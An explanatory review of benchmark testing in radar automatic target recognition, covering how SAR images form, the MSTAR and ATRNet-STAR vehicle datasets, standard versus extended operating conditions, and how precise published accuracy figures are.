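# Standard and extended operating conditions as tests of radar target recognition

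## What are the images, and what is an operating condition?

In automatic target recognition (ATR), a computer assigns a type to an object in sensor data. In the most studied radar version, a program receives a small image of one parked military vehicle and has to name the vehicle, such as a T-72 tank or a ZIL-131 truck. Since the late 1990s, researchers have tested these programs mostly on MSTAR, a public collection of images from a programme of the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). Some tests use images taken in nearly the same circumstances as the training images. Others deliberately change something, such as the angle of the radar, the equipment on the vehicle or the position of its turret. Neural networks now score about 99% on the first kind of test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) reproduced this figure with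 a current network. How meaningful the figure is depends largely on what the images contain.

### How the radar forms an image

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends microwave pulses sideways from a moving aircraft and records the echoes. It works at night because it supplies its own illumination, and in bad weather because its waves pass through cloud. An echo that returns after t seconds comes from an object ct/2 metres away, where c is the speed of light. The radar can distinguish two objects if their distances from it differ by more than c/(2B), where B is the bandwidth, the span of frequencies in the pulse. To distinguish objects whose distances differ by one foot (0.3 m), the radar needs a bandwidth of about 500 MHz.

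Separating objects along the flight path is harder. At a wavelength of 3 cm, an antenna one metre across spreads its beam over some 150 m of ground at a distance of 5 km, so a single pulse cannot distinguish two vehicles parked side by side. SAR solves this by recording echoes from many positions as the aircraft moves, keeping their phase (the point in its cycle that the returning wave has reached) as well as their strength. The distance from the aircraft to each point on the ground changes in a slightly different way, so each point produces its own phase history. To image a given point, a computer compares the recording with the history that point would produce and adds up the echoes. Those from that point reinforce one another and the rest largely cancel. The result is as sharp as if the aircraft had carried an antenna as long as the path it flew during the recording, which is why the method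 is called synthetic aperture radar. The resolution in this direction is λ/(2Δθ), where λ is the wavelength and Δθ is the angle, in radians, through which the line from radar to vehicle turns during the recording. At a 3 cm wavelength, a turn of about 3° is enough for a resolution of one foot at any distance.

A vehicle in such an image looks little like it would in a photograph. Smooth armour plate acts as a mirror and reflects most of the wave away from the radar. Corners, such as those where the side of the hull meets the ground or a box meets the deck, send the wave back to the radar after two or three bounces. The vehicle therefore appears as a cluster of bright points, which radar engineers call scattering centres, next to a dark shadow where it blocks the pulses from reaching the ground behind it. Grass and soil around the vehicle return a weak, grainy echo. Anything in the image that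 does not come from the vehicle counts as clutter.

Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf (2020) give the usual mathematical model of this in *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, a survey of work on MSTAR. The total echo E(f, φ) at frequency f and viewing direction φ is the sum of contributions from the scattering centres, each with its own strength, position, length and orientation. For a straight edge of length L, the contribution contains the factor sinc((2πf/c) L sin(φ − φ₀)), where φ₀ is the direction perpendicular to the edge. This factor first falls to zero when sin(φ − φ₀) = λ/2L, which is about 0.3° from the perpendicular for a three-metre edge and a wavelength λ of 3 cm. A long edge is therefore bright only briefly as the vehicle turns, and two images of the same tank from directions a few degrees apart can differ visibly.

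Two angles describe the radar's direction of view. The depression angle is how far below the horizontal the radar points to view the vehicle; 15° is shallow and 45° is steep. This angle affects the length of the shadow and how far tall parts shift in the image. The azimuth angle is the direction, measured around a full circle, from which the radar illuminates the vehicle, such as from the front, the side or behind.

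### The public MSTAR images

MSTAR stands for Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition. The fullest public description of the data comes from the Air Force side, in *The Adaptive SAR ATR problem set (AdaptSAPS)* by Wise, Fitzgerald and Ross. A Sandia National Laboratories sensor recorded the images in X-band (a wavelength of about 3 cm) at one-foot resolution. Collection 1 took place near Huntsville, Alabama, in September 1995, and collection 2 at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida, in November 1996. The release consists of chips, which are small images each cropped around one vehicle, ranging from 54 × 54 to 192 × 193 pixels. Every pixel has a magnitude and a phase, and a header records the vehicle's true type and the viewing geometry. A T-72 hull, about 7 m by 3.6 m, covers only about 23 by 12 resolution cells, so the images show little detail.

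There are 17,096 chips of 11 target types, at depression angles of 15°, 17°, 30° and 45°. Ten of the types are vehicles, with 14,557 chips between them. The other, SLICY, is a test object made of simple geometric shapes, and most researchers leave it out. The ten vehicle types cover 22 individual vehicles, each with its own serial number (23 with SLICY).

Wise and colleagues mark each vehicle as nominal or as a variant of one or more kinds. A version variant is a different model of the same vehicle type. A configuration variant has equipment added or removed, here fuel barrels or reactive armour (explosive blocks that protect the hull). Articulation means a movable part, such as a turret or hatch, is in a different position. The table adds up the paper's chip counts for vehicles that share a row, and a number after a plus sign is for chips with articulated parts.

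| Vehicle | Serial numbers | Collection | 17° | 15° | 30° | 45° | Variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 self-propelled gun | B01 | 2 | 299 | 274 | 288 | 303 | nominal |
| BMP2 infantry fighting vehicle | 9563, 9566, C21 | 1 | 698 | 587 | – | – | nominal |
| BRDM2 scout car | E71 | 2 | 298 | 274 | 287 + 133 | 303 + 120 | nominal; firing rack and sight port articulated |
| BTR60 troop carrier | K10YT7532 | 1 | 256 | 195 | – | – | nominal |
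| BTR70 troop carrier | C71 | 1 | 233 | 196 | – | – | nominal |
| D7 bulldozer | 92v13015 | 2 | 299 | 274 | – | – | nominal |
| T62 tank | A51 | 2 | 299 | 273 | – | – | fuel barrels |
| T72 tank | 132, S7 | 1 | 460 | 387 | – | – | nominal |
| T72 tank | 812 | 1 | 231 | 195 | – | – | fuel barrels |
| T72 tank | A05, A07, A10 | 2 | 894 | 819 | – | – | version |
| T72 tank | A04, A62, A63 | 2 | 897 | 822 | – | – | version, fuel barrels |
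| T72 tank | A32 | 2 | 298 | 274 | – | – | version, fuel barrels, reactive armour |
| T72 tank | A64 | 2 | 299 | 274 | 288 + 133 | 303 + 120 | version; turret and hatch articulated |
| ZIL131 truck | E12 | 2 | 299 | 274 | – | – | nominal |
| ZSU23/4 anti-aircraft gun | D08 | 2 | 299 | 274 | 288 + 118 | 303 + 119 | nominal; turret, gun and dish articulated |

The table omits SLICY, whose 2,539 chips cover the same four angles and five others close to them. At 45°, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list 288 chips for the 2S1 and 287 for the BRDM2, while the Air Force count is 303 for each.

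The uneven makeup of these data limits what anyone can test with them. Eight of the ten types are represented by a single vehicle. A program that scores well on "BTR70" has learned to recognise one particular BTR70, and the public data cannot show whether it would recognise another. The T72 is the main exception, with 11 vehicles and 46% of all vehicle chips, and it is the only type with version variants. About 79% of the vehicle chips were taken at depression angles of 15° or 17°, which give nearly identical views, and only four vehicles appear at 30° and 45°. The articulated chips exist only at those two steeper angles and come from different scenes within collection 2, so a program trained at 17° and tested on turned turrets is also being tested on a new angle and new ground.

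Vehicle type is also correlated with collection site. The BMP2, BTR60 and BTR70 are only in the Alabama collection, six other types are only in the Florida one, and only the T72 is in both. Wise and colleagues assumed that the collection made no significant difference and did not divide the data by it. This assumption is risky for programs that learn from whole chips, because they could use the ground around a vehicle to help identify it.

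The number of chips also overstates the number of distinct views. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf say the images cover the full circle in steps of 1°. But excluding articulated vehicles, there are 191 to 303 chips per vehicle at each depression angle, so the average step is about 1.2° to 1.9°. Shaya treats chips of one vehicle at neighbouring azimuths as near-duplicates and therefore never splits a set at random into training and test images.

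Even so, more than half of the studies on radar target recognition still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025). The Air Force still lists MSTAR on its public data site.

### Operating conditions

An operating condition is any property of the target, the sensor or the environment that affects the image. These three groups come from the Air Force, and Wise and colleagues apply them to MSTAR as follows. Target conditions include the vehicle's type, its serial number, its version and configuration, the position of its movable parts, and how often each type appears. Sensor conditions include the depression angle and any noise that a tester adds to the image. For the vehicle chips, the environmental condition is the collection an image belongs to. The separate MSTAR images of empty terrain show more varied environments, with trees, fences, buildings and open fields.

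Blackburn, Ross and colleagues justify listing conditions in this way by pointing out that people recognize things so easily that they have poor intuitions about what makes recognition hard for a computer. A tester who trusts those intuitions may vary something harmless and hold constant the one thing that would have made the program fail. The researchers also place a second layer of more abstract, "derived" conditions between the direct ones and a program's performance, since a list of causes does not by itself predict how much each one reduces accuracy.

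A standard operating condition (SOC) is a test under conditions close to those of training. On MSTAR, this means training at 17° and testing at 15°. An extended operating condition (EOC) is a test in which at least one condition differs markedly from training. *MSTAR extended operating conditions* (Keydel, Lee and Moore, 1996) lists articulation, configuration and partial concealment of the vehicle among the conditions to cover.

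"Standard" and "extended" describe how the test images relate to the training images. A chip at a 30° depression angle is an extended case for a program trained only at 17°, but a standard one for a program trained at 30°. Stephens, Ross and colleagues (2024) applied this idea in *Operating condition sampling strategies*, using mismatches in azimuth and depression angle to measure how performance varies with how well the training images represent the range of conditions in the test.

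### A newer data set

ATRNet-STAR, which Liu and colleagues built as a successor to MSTAR, has 40 types of civilian vehicle, from small cars to heavy trucks. A drone recorded them in five scenes (city, factory, sandstone, woodland and bare soil) at depression angles of 15°, 30°, 45° and 60°. Its radar used the X band in every scene and the somewhat shorter-wave Ku band everywhere except the city, with a resolution of 0.12 to 0.15 m. Coverage is uneven, as in MSTAR. Woodland and bare soil contain only 11 of the 40 types, and the azimuth step is 5° in the city but 30° elsewhere. The vehicles sit off-centre in their chips, and buildings and trees partly hide some of them in the more cluttered scenes. The published total of 194,324 images includes each image twice, once in slant range, where one axis is distance along the radar's line of sight, and once in ground range, after projection onto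 the terrain. Shaya counts 97,375 ground-range chips in the public release. The two halves do not match exactly because annotators labelled them separately, according to the official user guide, Journal of Radars' *高地·慧眼 ATRNet数据集 STAR 1.0 使用说明* (2025). Within each half, each band and each polarisation (the orientation of the wave on sending and receiving, with four combinations here) still counts as a separate image. The sandstone scene, for example, has 15,360 ground-range chips in the release (40 types × 4 depression angles × 12 azimuths × 2 bands × 4 polarisations), but only 1,920 distinct combinations of vehicle type and direction of view.

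### Accuracy and chance

Nearly all the results on these data sets are accuracies, meaning the share of test chips that a program names correctly. Researchers often add a confusion matrix, a table of true types against the program's answers, to show which types the program confuses. Chance level, the accuracy of random guessing when every type is equally likely, is 10% for the ten MSTAR vehicles and 2.5% for the 40 in ATRNet-STAR. An accuracy of 30% is therefore three times chance level on MSTAR and twelve times chance level on ATRNet-STAR.

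A program that ignores the image can sometimes do better than guessing each type equally often. In the ten-type standard test that Shaya uses, 587 of the 3,203 test chips show a BMP2, so a program that always answered "BMP2" would score 18%, compared with 10% for equal guessing. One percentage point is 32 chips, so two programs that score 98.9% and 99.3% differ by about a dozen chips, many of which may be near-duplicates of one another.

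Measuring accuracy this way also assumes that each chip contains a vehicle of a type on the list. In the working system that Wise and colleagues describe, the radar image may cover a square kilometre or more, and a first program picks out the spots that might be vehicles. They ran such a program over the 100 MSTAR images of terrain without target vehicles, and it returned 1,160 target-like chips of trees, small buildings, fence corners and similar objects. A program that can only choose among ten vehicle types would label every one of those chips as one of the ten.

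## Why were extended operating conditions defined?

Software can recognise a vehicle in a radar image by comparing the image with templates, which are stored images of known vehicles. The MSTAR program set out to show that computing the expected radar image from a three-dimensional model of the vehicle copes better with change. Templates cover only the situations in which someone has measured the vehicle, whereas a model can in principle supply the image of a tank with its turret turned 40°, even if no radar has ever recorded one. To demonstrate this advantage, the program needed tests in situations that the templates didn't cover, and the extended operating conditions provided them.

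Keydel and colleagues argued in 1996 that a model-based system can adjust its predictions to a new situation while running, without retraining, whereas a system that relies on measured examples is limited to what its reference collection contains.

### Recognition by prediction

An early Air Force report describes the design. Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues (1995), in *Feature and Extractor Evaluation Concepts for Automatic Target Recognition (ATR)*, give the program's goals as robust recognition of large numbers of targets, including articulated, occluded and variously configured ones. The system has six modules: focus of attention, indexing, search, predict, extract and match. The first two find places in the image that may contain a vehicle and draw up initial guesses about it. The other four then work in a loop:

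1. Search puts forward a hypothesis, for example a T-72 seen from the front left with its turret turned 30°.
2. Predict computes the features that such a vehicle should produce at the radar's known viewing angles.
3. Extract measures the same features in the actual chip, such as the positions of bright peaks, the shadow region and the vehicle's length. To save computing time, it measures only the features that Search requests.
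4. Match compares the two sets of features and returns a score, which Search can use to keep, change or drop the hypothesis.

The report sorts everything that affects an image into three groups. Class factors, such as the vehicle's type and orientation, are those the system is meant to determine. Known factors, such as the depression angle, are given to the system. Noise factors, such as detector noise, dents and minor articulations, are unknown, and the system does not estimate them. A good feature changes a lot with the class factors, little with the noise factors and predictably with the known factors.

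Whether to treat a condition as a class factor or a noise factor is partly a design choice. If the turret angle is a class factor, the system has to search over turret angles, which takes time. If it is a noise factor, the system needs features that hardly change when the turret turns, and those may be less useful for identifying the tank.

### The conditions on the list

Keydel and colleagues started from views all the way around the vehicle over a range of depression angles. To these they added articulation, changes of configuration, occlusion (something between the radar and the vehicle hides part of it) and three others:

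- **Squint angle.** This is how far ahead of or behind the perpendicular to its flight path the radar looks. In level flight, a tall part appears shifted at right angles to the flight path, while its shadow falls directly away from the radar. These two directions are exactly opposite when the radar looks straight out to the side. At a squint of 30° they are 30° out of line, so the same tank produces a differently shaped image.
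- **Layover.** The radar sorts echoes by distance, and the top of a tall object can be closer to the radar than its base. The top then appears shifted towards the radar and can land on top of a vehicle standing in front. At a depression angle of 30°, a ten-metre tree casts a shadow 17 m long and its top appears about 6 m too close.
- **Variation within a class.** Two vehicles of the same type are rarely identical.

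The tutorial illustrated the effect of each condition with synthetic images. It concluded that the effects can be profound enough to require algorithms that explicitly predict and reason about them.

### Why templates were expected to fail

In *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation*, a review for MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Dudgeon (1998) says that template matching can give good results when the vehicle's appearance is known, the background is statistically uniform, the vehicle stands out from it and some 50 to 100 pixels fall on the vehicle. MSTAR images meet the last condition, since a T-72 hull covers about 276 resolution cells. The first is harder to meet because the vehicle's appearance changes.

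A common way to score a template is by mean squared error, the average of the squared differences between its pixels and the chip's. Suppose a corner on the turret produces a bright point of strength *a* in one pixel, with darkness around it. If the corner disappears, the sum of the squared differences rises by *a*². If the turret turns and the point moves to another pixel, the sum rises by 2*a*², because the chip then differs from the template at both the old pixel and the new one. A part that moves can therefore hurt the score more than a part that is absent. With enough such changes, the template of a different vehicle may fit better than the right one.

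Even a vehicle on which nothing has moved can cause mismatches. Reflections from surfaces within the same resolution cell interfere with one another and produce a grainy pattern called speckle. Dudgeon points out that turning the line of sight by a few degrees barely changes the vehicle's shape in the image but changes the speckle considerably. A matcher that does not allow for this will count the difference as evidence against the correct vehicle.

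Worrell, Parker and Bryant tested mean-squared-error templates on MSTAR's problem. In earlier work, they had trained on some variants of a vehicle and tested on others, and found that certain vehicles varied enough within their type to make recognition difficult. Mixture templates improved both the identification of the vehicle and the estimate of its orientation. A template system can therefore handle variants to some extent, but it needs examples of the variation.

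Collecting those examples is the larger problem. Dudgeon lists hatches, doors and vents that open, toolboxes, fuel drums, cables and shovels that crews attach or remove, and trucks that may be loaded or empty, with or without a canvas roof. In a rough calculation with 72 azimuths (one every 5°), four depression angles, 36 turret positions and five pieces of equipment that may each be present or absent, a single tank needs 72 × 4 × 36 × 2⁵ = 331,776 templates. By comparison, the public MSTAR release has 17,096 target chips. El-Darymli, Gill and colleagues (2016), in the survey *Automatic Target Recognition in Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery*, call this growth a "combinatorial explosion" and say it affects all methods that rely on features or templates taken from example images.

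Models avoid the explosion only if their predictions are right, and El-Darymli and colleagues are sceptical about that too. Most of the prediction software in the work they surveyed leaves out the ground or the vehicle's shadow, or ignores speckle. It also needs a computer drawing of the vehicle made of small flat facets, and the accuracy of such drawings becomes more doubtful as the radar's resolution improves. They think systems that overlook these things can fail after small changes in conditions, which is the weakness models were supposed to fix. Building the model from real radar images would avoid the bad predictions, but it would require images covering every angle and every extended condition of interest, and models were used because such images were scarce.

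### Accuracy, extensibility and robustness

An evaluation of such a system has to show whether the model contributes anything beyond the measured examples, which a single accuracy figure cannot do. The Air Force researchers who evaluated MSTAR therefore developed a vocabulary for these evaluations. *Extensibility and other model-based ATR evaluation concepts* (Ross, Westerkamp and colleagues, 1997) names four performance concepts: accuracy, extensibility, robustness and utility. It ties them to the relationship between test data, training data and modelled conditions. *A Compact Methodology to Understand, Evaluate, and Predict the Performance of Automatic Target Recognition* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2014) describes the underlying scheme as a Venn diagram of four sets of conditions: those in the training data, those the system models, those in the test and those the system will meet in operation.

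Take a system that has measured images of a T-72 with its turret forward, together with a model of the tank whose turret can turn. The model does not include camouflage netting. Three test chips then pose three different problems:

| Test chip | In the training data? | Covered by the model? | Natural name for success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turret forward | yes | yes | accuracy |
| Turret turned | no | yes | extensibility |
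| Tank under netting | no | no | robustness |

The last column gives the most natural reading of the terms, though usage varies. It fits the 1995 report, in which a robust feature changes little with the noise factors, which are the things a system does not try to determine. But Wise and colleagues later used "robustness" for a system's ability to adapt to increasingly extreme conditions, without reference to a model. Utility would then be performance under the conditions of actual use.

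The distinction helps to diagnose failures. A template program that fails on turned turrets may only lack examples, and more measurements could fix that. A model-based program is supposed to cover turned turrets, so if it fails on them, there is a fault in its predictions or its search.

Ross and colleagues also defined efficiency, scalability and synthetic trainability as cost concepts. According to Li and colleagues, these cover the costs of collecting, storing and processing data. Without such measures, a comparison could be misleading, because a template system with all 331,776 images of the tank might well match a model-based one in accuracy and differ only in the cost of the measurements.

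### Changing one condition or several

The Air Force applied these ideas in regular independent evaluations, and Ross and Mossing review the first three years of them in *MSTAR evaluation methodology* (1999). Mossing and Ross had already reported on the November 1997 evaluation in *Evaluation of SAR ATR algorithm performance sensitivity to MSTAR extended operating conditions* (1998). That evaluation changed conditions one at a time and then several together. Mossing and Ross observed that tests close to the training conditions often give near-perfect results. Such tests do little to distinguish a good system from a mediocre one, which is a strong practical reason for having extended tests. They also warned that even their extended tests did not cover the battlefield problem.

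Testers usually changed one condition at a time, according to Higdon (2001) in *Utility of Experimental Design in Automatic Target Recognition Performance Evaluation*, a thesis that Ross sponsored at the Air Force Institute of Technology. They recorded a baseline, such as a T-72 on grass with its turret forward, from various directions, then turned the turret by 30° and recorded again. They returned the turret to its first position before changing anything else, so complex combinations were "seldom, if ever, tested".

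This leaves a gap, because the result for two changes together cannot be determined from the results for each alone and has to be tested. Suppose that either of two changes alone lowers accuracy from 95% to 80%. Subtracting the loss twice predicts 65% for both. Higdon recommends a logistic model instead, in which effects add up on the scale of the log odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, one change lowers the value from 2.94 to 1.39 and the second lowers it to −0.17, which corresponds to an accuracy of 46%, 19 points below the first prediction. Both calculations also assume that the changes do not interact, but they may well interact, for instance if a turned turret hides the one corner that still identified a tank without its fuel barrels.

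The number of tests needed to cover every combination of conditions grows quickly. With three conditions that each have two settings, changing one at a time takes four tests and covering all combinations takes eight. With ten conditions, the numbers are 11 and 1,024. Higdon proposes testing a carefully chosen fraction of the combinations, which can reduce the eight tests for three conditions to four. He had no opportunity to collect new images and demonstrated the benefits on simulated results, so the thesis supports the statistical argument but does not show how strongly conditions interact in real radar data.

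Test scores apply only to the combinations of conditions tested, however many there are. Dudgeon objected to simply running programs over large data sets because the results may give no insight into how a program would perform in a situation that the data lack. Later work tried to calculate performance in untested conditions. *ATR performance modeling concepts* (Ross, Baker and colleagues, 2016) describes models that take operating conditions as input and return the probabilities of the recognition program's possible outputs. It adds that developers have built many such models, but that an existing model rarely fits a particular need.

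### From the program to the public data

The public release of MSTAR images allowed researchers outside the program to run their own tests. In *Standard SAR ATR evaluation experiments using the MSTAR public release data set* (1998), Ross, Worrell and colleagues drew on the Air Force's experience with the MSTAR system to suggest general principles for such tests and run an experiment that followed them. The ten-type test that later became standard is one of many experiments the release made possible.

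Working with a fixed collection limited the conditions a tester could study. Higdon notes that COMPASE, the Air Force's evaluation centre, used "experiment design" to mean sorting existing images into groups and holding some back. Statisticians use the term for deciding which images to collect. Users of the public data can only sort, so they cannot request, for example, a chip of a T-72 with a turned turret at 17°. The conditions that Wise and colleagues list for the vehicle chips also leave out squint, occlusion and layover, all of which were on the 1996 list.

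The three-way distinction among accuracy, extensibility and robustness also became much less useful, because it depends on a difference between the conditions covered by a system's measured data and those covered by its models. A program trained only on MSTAR chips has no separate vehicle model, so a test condition is either close to its training data or not. This leaves the simpler division into standard and extended conditions. MSTAR's developers had devised tests to show the limits of learning from measured examples, and those tests became benchmarks for programs that learn this way, today mostly neural networks.

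The Air Force later tried another approach to unfamiliar conditions. In AdaptSAPS, which it released in 2003, Wise and colleagues let a program keep learning after its initial training. The recommended starting set is deliberately small, with 72 chips of a single T-72 at 17° and 72 chips of the easiest background. The program then works through "missions" of 120 chips each. For each chip, it decides whether a target is present and is given the correct answer before the next chip arrives. The first mission uses nominal T-72s and easy terrain. Later missions add T-72 variants, other vehicle types, small buildings, and trucks and bulldozers that the program should reject. None of the ten predefined missions includes articulated vehicles or a depression angle above 17°, so they don't test recognition of vehicles with turned turrets, which had been among MSTAR's original goals.

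## What does the standard test measure?

Most researchers who use MSTAR run the standard test, with training at 17° and testing at 15°. This test is much simpler than AdaptSAPS. A high score shows that a program can recognise the same vehicles under nearly the same conditions, but it is weak evidence that the program can recognise other vehicles of the same types. The best programs now score so close to 100% that the test is barely useful for ranking them.

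### The protocol

The test has five steps:

1. The researcher takes the ten vehicle types and leaves out SLICY, the geometric test object.
2. All 17° chips of the chosen vehicles go into the training set and all 15° chips go into the test set. Because the angle alone decides where a chip goes, two researchers who choose the same vehicles get the same two sets.
3. The researcher usually keeps only the magnitude of each pixel, discards the phase, and brings the chips to a common size, which differs from paper to paper.
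4. The program learns from the training chips and their type labels.
5. The program assigns one of the ten types to each test chip, and the researcher reports its accuracy.

The test has two common forms, which differ in how many individual BMP-2s and T-72s they include. Both forms include one vehicle of each of the other eight types.

| Form | Vehicles | BMP-2 serial numbers | T-72 serial numbers | Training chips (17°) | Test chips (15°) |
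|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One serial number per type | 10 | 9563 | 132 | 2,747 | 2,425 |
| All serial numbers | 14 | 9563, 9566, C21 | 132, 812, S7 | 3,671 | 3,203 |

The larger form is usually called "all serial numbers", although it leaves out the eight T-72s from the Florida collection. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf found that it was the most common ten-type test in the work they surveyed. Some descriptions of the smaller form add up to 2,426 test chips, including the table in *AConvNet pytorch*, a public reimplementation of a well-known network. That table lists one BMP-2 chip too many.

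### What stays the same

Only the depression angle changes by design between training and test, and a change of 2° hardly alters the image. The following stay the same:

- The physical vehicle. Every vehicle in the test set is also in the training set.
- Its equipment. The T-72 with fuel barrels has them in both sets.
- The site. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, used a very similar split and list a single collection and scene for each vehicle.
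- The sensor, with its wavelength and resolution.
- The list of possible answers. Every test chip shows one of the ten types that the program has learned.

The azimuth angles are nearly the same too. If each vehicle's training chips were evenly spaced around the circle, every test chip would have one within 0.8° of its own azimuth. The real spacing is less regular, but most test chips still have a very close counterpart in the training set. A program can therefore do well by finding the most similar training chip, without learning the general features that identify a T-62.

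### From templates to neural networks

The earliest programs compared each test chip with stored templates. Zhao, Principe and colleagues (2000), in *Synthetic aperture radar automatic target recognition with three strategies of learning*, found that three kinds of trained classifier performed better on MSTAR than standard template matching. One was a support vector machine, which treats each chip as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel (16,384 for a chip of 128 × 128 pixels) and finds the boundary between two types that leaves the widest margin to the nearest training chips on either side. Unlike a template, which records what a vehicle looks like, this boundary depends on how two types differ. In practice, support vector machines performed only slightly better than templates. Zhao and colleagues also measured how well their classifiers rejected vehicles that were not on the list,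 which the ten-type test does not measure.

Deep neural networks arrived in 2015. According to Wilmanski, Kreucher and Lauer (2016), in *Modern Approaches in Deep Learning for SAR ATR*, Morgan appears to have published the first result for a deep convolutional network on this problem, with an accuracy of nearly 93%. Such a network slides small filters over the image, each responding to a particular local pattern, and passes the results to further layers of filters. Morgan's first layer has 18 filters of 9 × 9 pixels. The last layer produces ten numbers, z₁ to z₁₀, one for each type. In the version that Wilmanski and colleagues built, the network turns these into probabilities:

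p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Training adjusts the filters to reduce the average of −ln p for the correct type.

Wilmanski and colleagues compared three training methods on the form of the test with all serial numbers, using Morgan's arrangement of layers and the same training chips each time. Accuracy was 89% to 92% with AdaGrad, which shrinks the adjustments to each weight as training goes on. It was 96.6% to 97.7% with manually tuned gradient descent and 97.5% to 98.5% with AdaDelta, which adapts its settings automatically. A difference of several points between two published networks may therefore come from how they were trained rather than from the designs the papers promote.

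Chen, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Target Classification Using the Deep Convolutional Networks for SAR Images*, changed the design instead. They found that ordinary convolutional networks overfitted severely on MSTAR, meaning that they matched the small training set too closely to do well on new chips. They therefore left out fully connected layers, which can add a very large number of weights because every unit has a separate weight for every value in the layer before it. The layer sizes given in *AConvNet pytorch* add up to about 304,000 weights, while a single fully connected layer of 1,000 units after the third stage would have needed about 3.1 million. They also trained on shifted copies of the chips. A window of 88 × 88 pixels fits into a chip of 128 × 128 in 1,681 positions, and these copies teach the network to tolerate an off-centre vehicle but add no new view of it.

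The all-convolutional network averaged 99% on the ten types, using the form of the test with one serial number per type. Wilmanski and colleagues published their 98% result in the same year, but they used the larger form, so the two results do not show which network is better.

By 2020, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf had averaged the results of many published methods, finding a mean of 96.5% with all serial numbers and 99.1% with one per type. In November 2026, Shaya reached 99.1% on the version with all serial numbers using each of two modern networks, ConvNeXt-Small, pretrained on photographs, and SARATR-X, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Any advantage of pretraining on radar images did not show up in the standard test.

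| Year | System | Form | Accuracy | Wrong chips (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Morgan's convolutional network | all serial numbers | nearly 93% | 230 |
| 2016 | The same layers, retrained by Wilmanski and colleagues with AdaDelta | all serial numbers | 97.5–98.5% | 50–80 |
| 2016 | All-convolutional network of Chen and colleagues | one per type | 99.1% | 21 |
| 2020 | Average in the survey by Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf | all serial numbers | 96.5% | 112 |
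| 2020 | Average in the same survey | one per type | 99.1% | 22 |
| 2026 | ConvNeXt-Small and SARATR-X, each trained by Shaya | all serial numbers | 99.1% | 29 |

On the smaller form of the test, the 2016 network already matched the 2020 average, which left almost no room for visible progress. The larger form had more room, but the rise from 96.5% to 99.1% overstates how much the best programs have improved, because the survey's averages include weak methods as well as strong ones.

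Even a general-purpose model now comes close to the best scores. Ramirez and colleagues adapted LLaVA-NeXT, which connects an image encoder to a language model with 7.3 billion parameters, to write out the vehicle's name. They trained only 0.06% of the weights and showed the model each training chip twice. On 11 types (the usual ten plus SLICY), the model averaged 97.7% over three runs in which it wrote a short description of each vehicle. In an earlier run, some of its wrong answers named vehicles that do not exist, such as a "D-72".

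Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, conclude that evaluation on MSTAR is approaching saturation. They still consider the dataset useful for standardised comparison, but think its small scale and limited variety may keep it from reflecting real conditions.

### Why more vehicles make the test harder

When the test includes all serial numbers, a program has to label three different BMP-2s as one type and three different T-72s as another. All six vehicles are in the training set, so the program is never tested on an unfamiliar one. But each type now covers a wider range of appearances, and one of the T-72s has fuel barrels that the others lack.

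Fine detail matters more when the test includes all serial numbers. In their survey, Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf compared convolutional networks with sparse representation classifiers, which approximate a test chip by combining a few training chips and choose the type whose chips give the closest match. The networks led by about 4 points with all serial numbers but by only 0.7 points with one per type. The survey attributes this to sparse representation methods shrinking the images first, which removes details that distinguish vehicles of the same type.

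Most of the difficulty seems to be in telling the BMP-2 from the T-72. Wilmanski and colleagues published a confusion matrix for their manually tuned run, taken at the lowest accuracy after training had levelled off, which was 96.6%. Of the 109 errors, 54 were BMP-2s that the network classified as T-72s, and only three were T-72s that it classified as BMP-2s.

BMP-2s and T-72s also make up more of the test chips in the larger form, 36% compared with 16% in the smaller one. If the network's accuracy on each type stays fixed and only the number of chips changes, its score rises from 96.6% to 97.3%. As a rough guide, the different mix could explain 0.7 of the 2.6 points between the survey's two averages. The rest probably comes from the greater variety within the two types and from the different sets of methods the two averages cover.

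The collection site may also contribute. All six of these BMP-2s and T-72s come from the Alabama collection. Ramirez and colleagues used a T-72 from Florida instead, and their model mainly confused the BMP-2 with the BTR-70, another Alabama vehicle. They suspect a bias in the data, either from the Alabama collection or from the software they used to convert the images of these two types. Their results are only loosely comparable with those of Wilmanski and colleagues, because the models and the number of vehicles also differ. But the shift in confusion from the T-72 to the BTR-70 is what one would expect if programs partly sort the chips by site and then make most of their mistakes within a site.

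### How precise the scores are

Another sample of test chips would give a slightly different score. If the chips were independent, the standard error of an accuracy p measured on n chips would be

√(p(1 − p)/n)

At 99% accuracy on 3,203 chips, the standard error is √(0.99 × 0.01/3,203) = 0.0018, or 0.18 percentage points. The 95% range extends about twice that on either side, from 98.7% to 99.3%. On the smaller form of the test, with 2,425 chips, the standard error is 0.20 points.

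Differences of a few tenths of a point between papers therefore mean little. For two programs tested on separate samples of 3,203 chips, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.18 = 0.25 points, so a gap would have to reach about half a point to be distinguishable from chance. *AConvNet pytorch* reports an accuracy of 99.34%, compared with 99.13% for the original network, a difference of five chips.

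Papers that use the same form of the test share the same test chips, so their programs can be compared more precisely, chip by chip. Suppose program A gets 32 chips wrong and program B gets 22 wrong, a difference of 0.3 percentage points in accuracy. If A also fails on every chip that B gets wrong, then A alone fails on ten chips and B alone fails on none. Two equally good programs would produce a split this uneven about once in 500 times. If the programs have only 12 errors in common, A alone fails on 20 chips and B alone fails on 10, and a split at least this uneven would occur about once in ten times. The same two accuracies can therefore be strong or weak evidence that one program is better, depending on which chips each got wrong, and accuracies and confusion matrices do not include that information.

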